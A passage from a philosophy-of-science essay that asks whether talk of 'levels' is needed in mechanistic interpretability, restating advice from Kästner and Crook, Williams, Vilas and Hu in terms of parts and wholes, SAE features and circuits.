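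Some findings do carry over, but for reasons that can be tested and that don't require the parts to share a level. We can infer from the design of a transformer that every attention head can move information between tokens. Kästner and Crook hope that findings about one language model will transfer to others, because developers increasingly use similar designs and because systems that do difficult tasks efficiently may have to do them in similar ways.

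### Advice that depends on levels

As defenders of the heuristic view said about biology, a word can help researchers ask good questions even if it doesn't correspond to layers in nature. The case for keeping "level" is strongest if researchers use it to give good advice that would be lost if they restated it without the word.

Williams and colleagues use nested mechanisms to argue that a network has no single true decomposition. They say that researchers tend to see feature splitting as a problem because of an assumption that there is one correct set of features. But nesting alone doesn't rule out a single correct set. A body consists of organs, which consist of cells, and there may still be only one correct way to divide it into cells. Two SAEs of different sizes also divide the same activity in alternative ways, and neither set of features is made of the other.

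Their argument relies more on its second premise, which is that science often needs several models that cut across one another, and that we should judge each decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and change a system for a given purpose. This premise applies directly to feature splitting, and we can state it without mentioning levels. The advice therefore still holds without talk of levels, and restating it this way shows which premise supports it. Whether a unique set of features exists remains an empirical question.

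Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers choose a level of abstraction arbitrarily, often because earlier studies used it, and ask them to justify the choice. Their example of a good choice comes from research on speech. Scientists had long thought that listeners must divide speech into segments. When they studied how the brain does this, they found it useful to ignore the detailed wiring of circuits and look at the rhythmic activity of groups of neurons. This choice was justified because the neural process matched a step that the task seemed to require.

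In a footnote, Vilas and colleagues warn against confusing levels of abstraction with levels of physical organization or with Marr's levels. Yet most of the levels of abstraction they list (neurons, circuits, modules and trajectories of activity) also differ in size or composition. Restated without levels, their advice is that researchers should explain why they chose those parts and why they described them in that much detail. The speech researchers could explain both, since they studied groups of neurons and left out the wiring, but someone who only justified "the level of circuits" might explain just one.

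Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to study as a hypothesis and checking it against evidence at "adjacent levels". When researchers find a neuron that responds selectively, they should ask whether the surrounding population carries the same information without that neuron. When they find a pattern across a population, they should ask whether a few neurons or a small circuit could produce the behaviour alone. This is good advice, as work on the prefrontal cortex shows. Researchers there could still read task information from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons.

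All of this can be restated as questions about parts and wholes, except the word "adjacent". Hu and colleagues use it to limit the work, since they don't expect anyone to check every possible level. But an MLP neuron belongs to a block, to a layer and perhaps to several circuits, and nothing makes one of these the next level up. A feature has no obvious next level down, because it isn't composed of neurons. Without the word, researchers have to say which whole or which parts they will check, and why. They have to make that choice anyway, but "adjacent levels" is a convenient placeholder until they do.

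Talk of levels is convenient early in an investigation. Researchers who ask at what level a network organizes a behaviour may not yet know whether the answer will concern the size of the parts, their arrangement or the detail of the description. Asking three separate questions is more exact, but it takes longer and could lead them to overlook a fourth. They lose little by asking the vague question first, as long as they don't treat the word "level" as part of the answer. Treating it that way has led to disagreements over where Marr's levels belong in a network.

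### A critic who still uses the word

Lena Kästner argued in *Integrating mechanistic explanations through epistemic perspectives* that levels of mechanisms can't integrate observations from different fields. Six years later, she and Barnaby Crook wrote that the best mechanistic explanations of AI systems are "multi-level". Their diagram puts a system's behaviour at the top, its components below and their own components at the bottom. They call this a nested hierarchy and cite Craver.

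This is less of a reversal than it seems. In her earlier paper, Kästner also sought multi-level explanations, and objected only that levels of mechanisms give no guidance on how to build them. In the programme she and Crook propose, researchers build them by finding robust patterns in a trained network that matter for what someone wants to know, then taking the mechanism apart and rebuilding it much as Rabiza describes. They need facts about composition, but never have to place the parts of two different mechanisms on the same level.

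Their main example, the curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, confirms this. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences, which is a gain in abstraction. The description follows the order of processing, from lines to curves. The diagram of nested circles shows only that the neurons are parts of the circuit and that the circuit helps to produce what the whole network does. It leaves out both the abstraction and the order of processing.

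The same is true of Kästner and Crook's reply to critics who think large models are too complex to explain. They say that nobody has to explain a model all the way down to "parameter-level". We can say instead that an explanation needn't account for every weight, because many weights may form a single pattern and the same pattern may recur in many places. Their programme can do without levels whether or not Fazekas is right that the core commitments of mechanistic explanation are incompatible with them. If he is right, giving up the word would also make their position more consistent.

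Kästner and Crook also need a way to combine measurements, since each method for studying a network detects only certain things. They compare this with scalp recordings of electrical activity, which reveal nothing about the brain's structure. To determine whether a feature that an SAE finds and a direction that a probe finds are the same thing, researchers have to compare what each method assumes and can detect, as Kästner recommended in 2018. A nested diagram can't settle this, since it shows where a part belongs only after researchers have identified it.
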